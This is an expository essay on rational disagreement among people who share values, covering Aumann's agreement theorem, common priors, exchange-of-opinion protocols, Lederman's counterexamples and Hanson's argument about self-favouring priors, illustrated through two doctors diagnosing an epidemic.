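# Disagreement between reasoners with the same values, and when each may blame the other's reasoning

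## What is left to disagree about when values are the same

People who want the same outcome often disagree about how to bring it about because they disagree about the facts. Philosophers have discussed such disputes since Sextus Empiricus, who argued before 235 AD that people who disagree face reasons of equal weight and cannot judge their own perspective superior. Economists took up the subject after Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that, under certain assumptions, rational people cannot knowingly disagree. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) draw on both traditions and point out that the theory covers any dispute in which the two sides agree about what would be true in each imaginable world and disagree only about which of those worlds is real. Such disputes include how old a car is and which candidate would bring more prosperity.

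In *The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by MBlume (2009), two doctors work in a village during an epidemic. One has tested many patients and is more than 99% sure that the disease is malaria. The other is more than 99% sure that it is bird flu. Both want the same villagers to live, so they disagree only about a matter of fact. Yet the first already thinks of the second as a "blinkered fool", even before MBlume turns the case into a game about ordering medicine.

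MBlume takes it as obvious that one of the two is failing at rationality. A commenter under the post disagreed. At least one doctor is nearly certain of something false, but a careful person can end up that way through unlucky test results. Being wrong is not the same as reasoning badly, so it is important to know when one person may infer bad reasoning from another's error.

### Values, credences and choices

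Decision theorists usually treat a choice as the product of two things, what a person values and what a person believes. The standard formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* (2015) takes from the statistician Leonard Savage, is

U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s)

Here f is an act, s runs over the possible states of the world, f(s) is the outcome of f in state s, u measures how good that outcome is, and P is how confident the person is that s is the actual state. The best act is the one with the highest U.

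Suppose each doctor can send for one drug, and the right drug saves 1,000 villagers while the wrong one saves nobody. For the first doctor, malaria drugs score 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 and bird-flu drugs score 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The second doctor's scores are reversed. Both use the same figure of 1,000, so only the probability P can make them choose differently. This assumes that both follow the formula. Two people with different attitudes to risk could share every value and belief and still choose differently, and some critics dispute the idea that beliefs and desires completely settle a choice.

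Two people have the same values, as the term is used here, when they would rank every gamble with known odds in the same order. A utility scale has no natural zero or unit, so multiplying u by a positive number and adding a constant changes no choice. One doctor may therefore feel the epidemic more keenly than the other and still have the same values.

How much two people disagree about what is true does not determine whether they disagree about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Disagreement* (2018) uses "belief-disagreement" for any difference in confidence and "action-disagreement" for disputes over whether to do something. With the payoffs above, a doctor who is 60% sure of malaria and a doctor who is 95% sure both order malaria drugs, even though they disagree about the disease. Doctors who are 51% and 49% sure hardly disagree about the disease, yet they order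 different drugs.

People can also suspend judgement in cases where they still have to act. The same entry describes a doctor, Laksha, who must choose between surgery and continued medication for a patient when every colleague considers the options equally good. Laksha can suspend judgement about which is better, but each day spent deciding is a day without surgery. Philosophers often find it convenient to restate a disagreement about action as one about the claim "we should do X", but someone still has to act.

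### Credences and how evidence changes them

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. A prior is the set of credences a person has, or would have, before taking in the evidence at issue. Cowen and Hanson explain that in some models the prior is what people believe at a real early moment, before anyone has learned anything, while in others it is only what a person would believe if sufficiently ignorant. Two people have a common prior if they would hold the same credences given the same information.

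Conditionalisation means updating credences on new evidence by Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* splits the rule into two steps. A reasoner first sets to zero its credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scales up the remaining credences by a common factor until they sum to 1. Suppose the first doctor starts with credence 0.5 in each disease and knows that a blood test comes back positive for 90% of malaria patients and 10% of bird-flu patients. A patient tests positive.

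| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria, positive test | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Malaria, negative test | 0.05 | 0 |
| Bird flu, positive test | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Bird flu, negative test | 0.45 | 0 |

The two surviving possibilities held 0.5 between them, so the doctor doubles each. The ratio between them, nine to one, stays as it was.

Test results of this kind are first-order evidence, which bears directly on the disputed claim. Higher-order evidence bears on how well someone has assessed the first-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of a pilot, Aisha, who works out from the gauges and maps that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Aisha then notices that the plane is at an altitude where thin air impairs pilots' reasoning without their feeling it, and where they get such sums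 right only half the time. The altitude is not evidence about how much fuel is in the tank, but it is evidence about whether Aisha's arithmetic can be trusted.

A colleague's contrary diagnosis may give a doctor indirect evidence about the disease, because it may reflect patients whom only the colleague has examined. It may also suggest that the doctor has misread their own results.

How much weight a contrary opinion deserves depends on who holds it. An epistemic peer is someone you judge as likely as you are to be right on the question, before counting the disagreement. Peers may differ in ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and freedom from bias, as long as the differences cancel out. Two incompetent reasoners can be peers, although philosophers mostly discuss competent ones.

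The clause "before counting the disagreement" raises a difficulty, because one person may regard another as a peer only until they disagree. The *Disagreement* entry contrasts two cases. In the first, Danny and Janice have often given different answers to mathematics homework, and in those cases each has been right 40% of the time, with both wrong in the remaining 20%. The next time they differ, Danny has no reason to favour his own answer. In the second, someone is very confident that the planet is warming and thinks an acquaintance, Taylor, equally likely to judge the matter correctly. But this person also thinks that if Taylor turned out to deny the warming, there would be a 95% chance that Taylor was the one mistaken. Each of the village doctors may have thought of the other as this person thinks of Taylor.

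### Four sources of a difference in credence

The simplest source of disagreement is different information. If one doctor has tested patients at the river and the other has tested patients on the hill, both may have reasoned perfectly. Neither can fault the other's reasoning, since each can see that they would have reached the other's view from the other's results. They should pool their results, which should end the disagreement.

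Different priors are harder to deal with. If the second doctor starts with a credence of 0.1 in malaria and sees the same positive test as the first, Bayes' rule yields 0.5. The first doctor reached 0.9, and both applied the rule correctly. More shared evidence would normally close the gap, because every independent positive result multiplies the odds on malaria by nine. After three positives, the first doctor is above 99.8% and the second is near 98.8%. A doctor who was still 99% sure of bird flu after those three results would have had to start with odds of about 72,000 to 1 against malaria. But priors also include opinions about what the evidence means. A doctor who thinks the test comes up positive just as often in bird flu as in malaria would not change their credence after any number of positives.

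Theorists disagree about whether a person may be blamed for a prior. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior whose credences are consistent with each other. Objective Bayesians also require a prior to be unbiased, which they usually take to mean spreading credence evenly unless there is a reason not to. According to Hanson (2006), Aumann argues that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. The economists Stephen Morris and Faruk Gul did not find this argument compelling. On the most permissive view, the first doctor can call the second's prior strange but not mistaken. Cowen and Hanson point out that evidence rarely settles a question with certainty, so if any prior is acceptable, almost any belief is too.

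With errors of calculation, there is no such doubt about whether something went wrong. Suppose a doctor whose prior for malaria is 0.1 sees one positive test, so the right answer is 0.5. But the doctor remembers that 90% of malaria patients test positive, confuses this with 90% of those who test positive having malaria, and announces 0.9. The first doctor reached the same number by correct steps from a prior of 0.5, so a colleague who hears only the number cannot tell whether the doctor miscalculated or started from an unusual prior. When two people with the same prior and the same evidence reach different answers, at least one has miscalculated, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

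The last source of disagreement is a difference in how much each reasoner trusts the other, which matters once they know they disagree. Suppose the first doctor is 99% confident that the patient has malaria, then learns that the colleague has diagnosed bird flu. If the first doctor thinks the colleague's diagnoses are right 99% of the time, and that their errors are independent, the two diagnoses cancel and confidence in malaria falls to 50%. If the first doctor thinks the colleague is right 90% of the time, it falls only to about 92%, and if no more often than a coin toss, it stays at 99%. If each doctor trusts the other little enough, both can learn the other's conclusions and barely change their minds.

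This source partly overlaps with the others. The doctors may rate each other differently because each has seen a different part of the other's record, and Cowen and Hanson treat who judges better as one more question on which two people should combine what they know. Or one doctor may start out convinced of reasoning better than other people, which is a matter of priors. Either way, a doctor who rates the colleague low is already criticising the colleague's judgement, which a doctor who only has different information about the disease need not do. Differences in priors or calculation also give each doctor something to fault in the other's reasoning. All of this assumes that the doctors say what they think. Cowen and Hanson doubt that lying explains much ordinary disagreement, since people accuse their opponents of insincerity far more readily than they admit to it.

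### Telling a difference in belief from a difference in values

In the story, the doctors have the same values by assumption. In real cases, someone has to find out whether two people share values, and people's choices are a poorer guide to their values than one might expect.

Savage showed that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms, an observer can derive a probability function and a utility function from them. One axiom, State Neutrality, requires that the ranking of outcomes stay the same whichever state is actual. The *Decision Theory* entry gives a counterexample in which lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one. The usual remedy is to describe outcomes more finely, as "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theory also needs preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that delivers "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold.

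If the worth of an outcome can vary with the state, an observer cannot separate credences from values by watching choices. The expected utility formula uses only their product, so the observer can replace the credence P(s) with another credence Q(s), multiply the utility in that state by P(s)/Q(s), and leave every product unchanged. This works as long as Q does not give zero to a state that P treats as possible.

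The first doctor, for example, scored malaria drugs at 990 and bird-flu drugs at 10. A doctor who thinks the two diseases equally likely, but values rescuing 1,000 malaria patients at 1,980 and 1,000 bird-flu patients at 20, would give the same scores. The second doctor's choices fit the same equal probabilities with the two values swapped. On this description, the doctors agree about the facts but care about different patients. New test results would not show which description is right, because each result multiplies the product of probability and value by the same factor under both. A conclusive diagnosis would not show it either, since the doctor would order the right drug in both cases.

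Cowen and Hanson note that any other prior would predict a person's choices equally well if the person's state-dependent utility were changed to match. They add that one could therefore defend common priors as a convention of language that describes differences between people as differences in utility and information. Economists have roughly followed this convention. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why they accepted personal utilities but in practice resisted personal probabilities, when Savage's theory derives both separately for each decision-maker.

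*Rationality Requires Common Priors* (Hanson, 2018) gives the better answer to the rescaling argument. If rescaling lets us assume common priors without losing anything, it also lets us assume different priors, so it cannot show which assumption is right. People also mean different things when they call an event unlikely and when they say its outcome matters less to them. A doctor who insists on malaria is making a claim about parasites in the blood, and would deny giving bird-flu patients a fiftieth of the weight they deserve. But this denial is something the doctor says, and the doctor's orders alone would not reveal it. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) argues that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility must appeal to preferences that extend beyond choices.

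Two doctors in one village can usually find out by talking whether they disagree about values or only about facts. In public disputes, talking may not be enough. A voter may oppose a flood barrier because they doubt it would work or because they care little for the people behind it, and an opponent who sees only the vote can choose either explanation. Accusing someone of bad reasoning makes sense only after ruling out a difference in values.

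### The two questions

Once the values are the same, two questions remain. One is how each side comes to blame the other's reasoning, and whether both can do so by reasoning consistently from their own premises. The other is whether, and how much, learning of the disagreement should lower a person's confidence.

The second question can be about whether a person responds rationally to the news that others disagree, or about whether the credence that person ends up with is rational. The *Disagreement* entry separates the two. Suppose Jack hears a bump in the night and concludes that there is an intruder upstairs or downstairs, despite long experience of noises from cats, dogs and an old house. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and infers that the intruder is downstairs. His inference is faultless, but the resulting belief is still unreasonable. Similarly, a doctor who misread the blood tests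 may give a colleague's dissent the right weight and still end up with a credence the tests don't support.

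## Why different information alone cannot sustain an open disagreement

Two doctors who disagree only because they have tested different patients can settle the matter by pooling their results. Aumann's theorem shows that they can agree without sharing any results. If they started from a common prior, their credences must be equal once those credences are common knowledge, meaning that each doctor knows both credences, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

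### Aumann's theorem and its proof

Suppose two people have a common prior, and each conditionalises on what they have learned. Let q₁ and q₂ be their posteriors, the credences they then have in some event. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if q₁ and q₂ are common knowledge between them, then q₁ = q₂.

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Everyone can therefore know something without it being common knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late but thinks that nobody else knows. Once one student says it aloud to the class, they all know that everyone knows.

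Aumann represented a person's information by a partition, which divides the possible states of the world into non-overlapping groups. The person can tell which group contains the true state, but cannot tell the states within that group apart. Suppose the village could be in any of nine equally likely states, and the disease is malaria in states 3 and 4 and bird flu in the rest. The first doctor's tests show whether the true state is in {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8,9}. The second doctor's tests show whether it is in {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} or {9}. Each doctor knows what the other's tests can distinguish, but not the results.

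The true state is 1. The first doctor has narrowed the possibilities to {1,2,3}, and the patient has malaria in one of these states, so the first doctor's credence in malaria is 1/3. The second doctor has narrowed them to {1,2,3,4}, and the patient has malaria in two of these, so the second doctor's credence is 1/2. Each doctor can work out the other's credence. The first knows that the second has narrowed the possibilities to {1,2,3,4}. The second knows that the first has narrowed them to {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, and the first's credence would be 1/3 in either case.

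So the doctors disagree, and each knows both credences, but the credences are not common knowledge. The second doctor cannot rule out state 4. In that state, the first doctor would know only that the state is 4, 5 or 6, and could not tell whether the second doctor's credence was 1/2 or 0. The second doctor therefore does not know that the first knows the second's credence.

*Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, a forum post that explains the proof, gives a mechanical test for common knowledge. The test merges overlapping groups from the two partitions until no groups overlap. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it is true in every state of the merged group that contains the true state. In the example, {1,2,3} overlaps {1,2,3,4}, which overlaps {4,5,6}, and the chain continues to state 9, so the merged group contains all nine states. The first doctor's probability of 1/3 is not common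 knowledge, because it would be 0 in state 7.

To prove the theorem, suppose the two posteriors for malaria are common knowledge, and let M be the merged group that contains the true state.

1. M is made up of whole groups from the first doctor's partition, and in each of those groups the first doctor's posterior is q₁.
2. An average of equal numbers is that same number, so the probability of malaria given only that the true state is in M is also q₁. In symbols, if C runs over the first doctor's groups inside M, then P(malaria and M) = Σ P(malaria and C) = Σ q₁ · P(C) = q₁ · P(M).
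3. M is also made up of whole groups from the second doctor's partition, so by the same argument the probability of malaria given M is q₂.
4. Both doctors have the same prior P, so P(malaria given M) is a single number, and q₁ = q₂.

The second step rests on a familiar idea. Someone who knows that they will hold 1/3 whatever they learn should hold 1/3 already.

### How an exchange of opinions ends in agreement

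The theorem applies to people whose opinions are already common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis 1982) shows that two people with a common prior and finite partitions will reach that point if they take turns announcing their credences and revise them after each announcement. The doctors' exchange runs as follows.

| Speaker | Credence in malaria | States the announcement excludes | States still publicly possible |
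|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where the first doctor would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Second doctor | 1/2 | 5 and 6, where the second doctor would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| First doctor | 1/3 | 4, where the first doctor would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Second doctor | 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

The first two announcements change neither doctor's credence, because each doctor could predict what the other would say. The third announcement, in which the first doctor repeats 1/3, lets the second doctor rule out state 4 and lower their credence from 1/2 to 1/3. If the true state were 4, the first doctor would have known at the start only that it was in {4,5,6}. The second doctor's announcement of 1/2 would then have ruled out 5 and 6, and the first doctor would now be certain of malaria instead of repeating 1/3.

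If there are finitely many states, the exchange must end because the announcements eventually run out of states to exclude. Once a full round of announcements excludes nothing, both credences are common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal. This can take many rounds. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct a case in which the two people repeat the same conflicting opinions until they agree at step n.

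The credence they agree on is not always the one that their pooled evidence supports. Suppose each doctor tosses a fair coin in private, and they discuss whether the two coins match. Each has credence 1/2 however their own coin landed, so both credences are common knowledge from the start and announcing them is useless, even though showing the coins would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. If both coins land heads 51% of the time, a doctor who sees heads has credence 0.51 and a doctor who sees tails has credence 0.49, so each can infer the other's coin from the credence they announce. But this requires exact credences. If the doctors rounded to the nearest tenth, both would say 0.5 and learn nothing about the other's coin.

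Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) later asked what an outsider could learn from the transcript of such an exchange. In *Rational Dialogues*, they proved that any finite sequence of alternating credences could be the opening of a conversation between two perfect reasoners with a common prior, except that if one speaker announces a credence of 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. In one of their examples, the speakers agree on 1/4 for four announcements in a row and then both move to 3/4. In another, one speaker says 3/4 every time, while the other answers 1/4 twice before agreeing.

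This is a reason not to infer bad reasoning from a person's stubbornness. But the proof lets us choose what each speaker might have known. An observer who knew the possible results of the two doctors' tests could rule out many transcripts.

### Predicting what the other side will say next

Conversations rarely reach the point where everyone is sure that nobody will change their mind again. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved that even before that point, if two people have a common prior, neither can publicly predict whether the other's next estimate will be higher or lower than their own.

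Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* gives an example in which Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. In ordinary life, Alice might expect Bob to go up to 10% or 15% out of respect for her judgement. But if both are perfect reasoners with a common prior, Bob's next estimate should be 90% on average. Bob now knows that the true state is one in which Alice would say 90%, and the average chance over all such states is 90%. His private information divides those states into smaller groups, but the average over the groups is still 90%.

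The restriction to public predictions is necessary because the first doctor, after announcing 1/3, knows privately that the second will give a higher estimate, 1/2. Aaronson therefore overstates the result when he equates Alice's own expectation of Bob's next estimate with her estimate. He also overstates it in his talk *The Communication Cost of Agreement* when he says that Alice can never predict the direction in which Bob will disagree.

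The first doctor cannot announce the prediction without making it false. If the first doctor were looking at {4,5,6}, they would expect the second's answer to average 1/6, which is lower than the first doctor's own answer of 1/3. So if the first doctor said "you will go higher than me", the second would infer that the state was in {1,2,3} and would also answer 1/3.

Real disputants routinely break this rule. Each of the village doctors would readily announce that the other will name the wrong disease again. So an observer can see them depart from the model while they are still arguing.

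### How long agreement takes

Aaronson disproved his initial conjecture that honest people go on disagreeing only because the conversation they would need is impossibly long. Suppose two people with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1. He proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they reach a point within the first 1/(δε²) messages where their estimates differ by at most ε. For example, 64 messages are enough to bring their estimates within 1/4 of each other with probability at least 3/4. The bound does not depend on how much either person knows.

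The proof tracks the square of a person's estimate, averaged over all the states. After one person announces an estimate, the listener's average square exceeds the speaker's by the average squared gap between their estimates. Each message therefore raises the average square by at least δε² as long as the two estimates are more than ε apart with probability at least δ. Since the average square can't exceed 1, there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages. In the doctors' exchange, the average square starts at 2/27 for the first doctor, rises to 3/27 after the first message and 4/27 after the second, and stays there.

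A bound of the same order also holds if each person says only whether their estimate is "high", "low" or "medium" compared with that of an eavesdropper who knows the prior and has heard the whole conversation. But Aaronson constructed cases in which announcing estimates takes nearly 1/ε² messages, because each announcement that settles one difference creates another. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends bounds of this kind to people who estimate several quantities at once.

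These results cover only the number of messages, and working out what to say in each one is much harder. Aaronson gave a procedure that lets people with limited computing power imitate the exchange so well that nobody could tell them from perfect reasoners. The number of steps does not depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even for the loose standard of agreeing to within 1/4 with probability 3/4, that expression equals 262,144, and Aaronson concedes that the procedure is not practical.

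The probability of agreement is also calculated from the shared prior, so if that prior is badly inaccurate, the two people may still fail to agree. Even so, they would start the conversation expecting to end up close together, and Aaronson notes that adversaries enter real arguments with nothing like this expectation.

Two people must still nearly agree if their common knowledge is slightly imperfect. In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced common knowledge with common belief to degree p. Something is common belief to degree p if everyone has credence of at least p in it, everyone has credence of at least p that everyone does, and so on. If two people's posteriors are common belief to degree p, the gap between them has an upper limit, which shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. *Belief inducibility and informativeness* describes a similar result by Arieli and colleagues for two people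 with a common prior. So a little doubt about whether the other person heard correctly cannot explain a gap like the one between the village doctors, who are each 99% sure of a different disease.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The most obvious way to allow open disagreement is to drop the assumption of a common prior. Doctors who start from different priors can see the same test result, tell each other their credences as often as they like, and still have no reason to change them. However, Ziv Hellman has shown that people with nearly the same prior must nearly agree. The dispute over whether rational people can have different priors matters most when the priors are about who reasons better.

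A second way out is to deny that the opinions are common knowledge. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* argues that this requirement is much stricter than it sounds. The easiest way to meet it is for people to share all their evidence, but then the theorem isn't needed to predict agreement. People who exchange only opinions have to deduce from each stated probability what the other must have seen. To do this, each must know the other's partition and know that the other knows theirs.

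Theorists justify the assumption by including what each person knows in the description of each state, so that anyone who understands the states also understands the partitions. That works as a definition, but people have trouble even multiplying three-digit numbers in their heads, and they will not reason this way about a real dispute. According to the post, honest truth-seekers with a common prior may rationally keep disagreeing because they have not finished exchanging information.

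The philosopher Harvey Lederman doubts that common knowledge explains much of human behaviour. His thesis, *Uncommon Knowledge*, discusses two generals who will win only if both attack, and who can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp. On the usual analysis they never attack, because the last message might always have been lost, so they never gain common knowledge. Lederman finds it absurd that generals who had exchanged seventeen messages would still not attack.

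But open disagreement does not depend on such doubts. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman describes cases in which two people have common knowledge of each other's credences and those credences still differ. Aumann's model implicitly treats other facts as common knowledge too, including which prior the two people share, that both conditionalise on their evidence, and that both have learned only truths. All of these can be true without being common knowledge, and then Aumann's proof fails.

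One of Lederman's cases works like the roll of a fair die. Arnheim learns whether the result is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, and Diotima learns whether it is in {1,2} or {3,4,5,6}. Arnheim's credence that the result is 1 or 6 is 1/3 either way. Diotima's is 1/2 if she learns {1,2}. If she learned {3,4,5,6}, her credence should be 1/4, but she would mistakenly arrive at 1/2 again.

The result is in fact 1, so Diotima has made no mistake, and neither has Arnheim. Each would hold the same credence whatever the roll, so it is common knowledge that he holds 1/3 and she holds 1/2. If Arnheim could be sure that Diotima always updates correctly, he would infer from her 1/2 that the result was 1 or 2, and would move to 1/2 himself. But he cannot rule out a 3, in which case she would hold 1/2 by mistake, so he learns nothing about the result from her credence.

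Uncertainty about priors can have the same effect. Another pair, Evens and Odds, have the same prior in the actual state, but Odds has a different one in some other states. Evens always assigns probability 1/2 to the claim that the number is even, and Odds always assigns it 1/3. Lederman shows that the disagreement can persist even if it is common knowledge that the two share a prior, as long as it is not common knowledge which prior they share.

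In Lederman's simplest case, one person is certain of a true claim. A second person thinks the first would be just as certain if the claim were false, and so learns nothing from that certainty. Both have only true beliefs, yet they disagree openly and permanently. In the conversations that *Rational Dialogues* describes, the second person would have to accept the claim at once, because both speakers know that a rational person who expresses certainty is right.

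These cases weaken Morris's 1995 argument that the common prior assumption must be wrong because it rules out open disagreement among apparently rational people. Open disagreement may instead come from doubts about how the other person reasons, and those doubts can be reasonable even when the other person has reasoned perfectly.

Actual mistakes can do more damage than doubts about them. Suppose the true state of the village is 4, so the disease is malaria. The first doctor's evidence leaves states {4,5,6} possible, and the second's leaves {1,2,3,4}. The first doctor puts the probability of malaria at 1/3, and the second puts it at 1/2. After hearing the second doctor's answer, the first should be certain of malaria, but mistakenly repeats 1/3. The second doctor trusts the first completely, so rules out state 4 and also says 1/3. They now agree, although their combined evidence proves that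 the disease is malaria.

The standard model does not allow for such a mistake, or for the suspicion of one. It contains no state in which a doctor has misread the tests, so a doctor whose colleague disagrees can conclude only that the colleague has seen something different. A commenter under *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* pointed out that someone who meets open disagreement can revise either their view of the topic or their belief that both parties are rational enough for the proof to apply. In Aumann's model only the first revision is possible. The village doctors have both made the second, and they cannot use the theorem to check whether they were right to, because it assumes that neither of them reasons badly.

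## Disagreement about who reasons better

The economist Robin Hanson extended Aumann's model to people who know they make mistakes, so that it could describe disputes in which each side thinks the other has made a mistake. He found that if such people have a common prior and still disagree openly, they must also disagree about how well one of them reasons.

### When nobody calculates perfectly

In an example from Cowen and Hanson, John and Mary look out of neighbouring windows and see a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. Suppose that, however often they exchange opinions, John keeps saying the car is six years old and Mary keeps saying it is three.

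Hanson (1998), in *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, treats each statement as the sum of two numbers:

stated estimate = perfect estimate + error

The perfect estimate is the one that someone with the same prior and the same information would give if they could calculate without limit. The error can be any size and can vary between situations. A person's average error is taken over a set of possible situations, weighted by the prior. Here, that set contains the situations in which John and Mary would openly disagree in this way.

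Suppose there are two such situations, equally likely, and the car is three years old in one and five in the other. John saw nothing that distinguishes them. Mary saw the headlights, from which a perfect calculator could tell the car's age, but she can't work it out and says three in both situations.

| Car's true age | Perfect estimate for John | John says | John's error | Perfect estimate for Mary | Mary says | Mary's error |
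|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | +2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | +2 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Average: 4 | 4 | 6 | +2 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

The two perfect estimates have the same average, because each has the same average as the car's true age under the shared prior. So the three-year gap between what John says and what Mary says must equal the gap between their average errors, 2 − (−1) = 3. The two gaps are equal whatever the errors are.

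Anyone who expected to overestimate by two years on average would do better to subtract two years, and Hanson proves that removing the average error in this way minimises the expected squared error. People who have tried to do this should therefore put their own average error at about zero. But if John puts his at zero, he must put Mary's at −3, and by the same reasoning Mary must put John's at +3. They then disagree about John's average error by three years, as much as they disagree about the car. In the example both are wrong, since John's average error is +2 and Mary's is −1.

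The theorem has several conditions. John and Mary must have a common prior. They must be nearly sure that they are in an open dispute. Each must put their own average error near zero, and both must take it for granted that the other does so too. They must also understand the arithmetic. None of this has to hold exactly. Let ε be the gap between their estimates, R the range of possible answers, and p how often each of them is right, at worst, when they think they are in an open dispute of this kind. If the other conditions hold exactly, their opinions of John's average error differ by at least

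p · ε − 2(1 − p) · R

For cars between 0 and 20 years old and a gap of three years, this comes to 2.57 years when p is 0.99 and 0.85 years when p is 0.95. When p is below about 0.93, the expression is negative, so no conclusion follows from it.

Hanson became more cautious about what the theorem shows. When Hanson (1997) announced a draft on a mailing list, he titled it *Disagreements are about Computation, Not Information* and concluded that disagreements must be fundamentally about computation. In the published version, Hanson (2003) made the title a question, *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?*, and wrote only that the result suggests this.

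He thinks information is not the source because average error is the same number in every situation. If the car is three years old, Mary is exactly right about it, but her average error is still −1 and John's is still +2. Anyone who knew the prior, what each of them could have seen and how each would have answered could calculate both averages without looking at the car. So if John and Mary disagree about John's average error, neither can explain this by saying the other missed something at the window.

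Hanson compares this to a disagreement about π. Two people agree that a gold coin has a radius of 10 and a thickness of 0.1, and that gold is worth $100 per unit of volume. One uses 3.14 for π and values the coin at $3,140, while the other uses 22/7 and values it at about $3,143. Looking at the coin again won't help them, because they disagree only about a calculation that neither has finished. Evidence may still help people who can't finish a calculation. Someone who could not calculate π could measure a few round objects, and John and Mary could look up how often each has been right about cars.

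A commenter in the thread under *The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma* skimmed the paper and suspected that it still relied on unrealistic assumptions about how well the two people know each other's minds. Even without such assumptions, the commenter did not find it surprising that people who openly disagree also disagree about how well each of them thinks.

The first complaint has some merit. By the formula, the result quickly disappears when people are unsure that they are in an open dispute, and people in real disputes rarely assume that the other side has corrected for its own biases. But the conclusion is less obvious than the commenter suggests. People often say that an opponent is as good a judge as they are and has just seen different things. If John and Mary meet the conditions, they can't both say this and go on disagreeing.

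Lederman's die case shows that a reasoner's average error is a poor guide to her error on a single occasion. Arnheim and Diotima openly hold credences of 1/3 and 1/2. Diotima's credence is too high by 1/4 on four of the six possible results and exactly right on the other two, so her average error is 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. Arnheim's is zero, so the difference between their average errors equals the gap between their credences. On the actual roll Diotima's credence was exactly right, so Arnheim would be right about her average error but wrong to infer that she had reasoned badly this time.

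### Believing oneself the better reasoner

Since people can pool what they know about each other's track records, Cowen and Hanson attribute lasting disagreement to self-favouring priors. Someone with such a prior assumes, without evidence, that they reason better than others.

Their explanation combines such priors with random influences on belief. People's conclusions depend partly on their mood, how they first heard a subject framed and what else came to mind. These accidents explain why two people start out with different opinions, but not why they still disagree after discussion. If John knew that his opinion depended on such accidents, he would treat Mary's as the product of different accidents and average the two. He has a reason not to do this only if he thinks he resists such influences better than she does. If Mary thinks the same of herself, they can end up in a lasting dispute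 on any new topic where chance has given them different first impressions.

Cowen and Hanson also give a reason why this one belief should matter so much. People can form detailed opinions on many more topics than there are bits in human DNA, so nobody can be born with a separate prior opinion about each. But DNA could easily encode the single belief that one reasons better than others.

A self-favouring prior is odd because it makes the answer to which of two people reasons better depend on which of them is asking. Suppose John accepts that people tend to flatter themselves, and that this applies to him too. He would then say that if he had been Mary, he would have thought Mary reasoned better. Mary would likewise say that if she had been John, she would have thought John reasoned better. They agree about what each of them would think in either position, yet each still favours their own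 reasoning.

Cowen and Hanson call the principle that this violates indexical independence. An indexical fact is a fact about who, where or when one is, such as "I am John". Under indexical independence, such facts make no difference to prior credences about everything else:

P(John is right | all relevant facts about John and Mary, and I am John) = P(John is right | all relevant facts about John and Mary, and I am Mary)

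They defend the principle by appealing to ordinary ideas about causes. John's chance of being right about the car may depend on his eyesight, intelligence and experience with cars. Once someone knows enough such facts, it doesn't help to add that the person called "I" is John. They allow for odd cases. If John has amnesia but remembers being very clever, he learns something about John's intelligence when he finds out that he is John. But they think such cases don't belong in a discussion of priors.

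*The impossibility of a Bayesian liberal?*, a paper in political theory, argues that Aumann's theorem conflicts with a central tenet of political liberalism, that people can rationally agree to disagree about what makes a life good. It proposes relaxing indexical independence to remove the conflict.

Cowen and Hanson claim that most disagreement is dishonest. They call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because people systematically break standards of rationality that they profess and apply to others. They do not mean that people lie, and they do not try to settle whether self-favouring priors are irrational.

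Their evidence about those standards comes from everyday criticism. People object when a school administrator favours their own child for an award, when a judge hears a case in which they have an interest, or when a manager overrules better-qualified subordinates on an engineering question. The critics usually grant that the person sincerely believes the flattering conclusion, but object that the person lacks sufficient reason to believe it. So people disapprove of self-favouring beliefs in others but appear to hold such beliefs themselves.

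Cowen and Hanson give two reasons why people go on doing this. Confidence is useful, since a salesperson who believes in the product sells more of it, and a scientist who is too optimistic about a project may work harder on it. A self-favouring prior is also easier to deny than a contradiction, because the accused can always reply that the other side has the problem. Even academics who accept the theory of disagreement go on disagreeing with each other, and several told Cowen and Hanson that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest.

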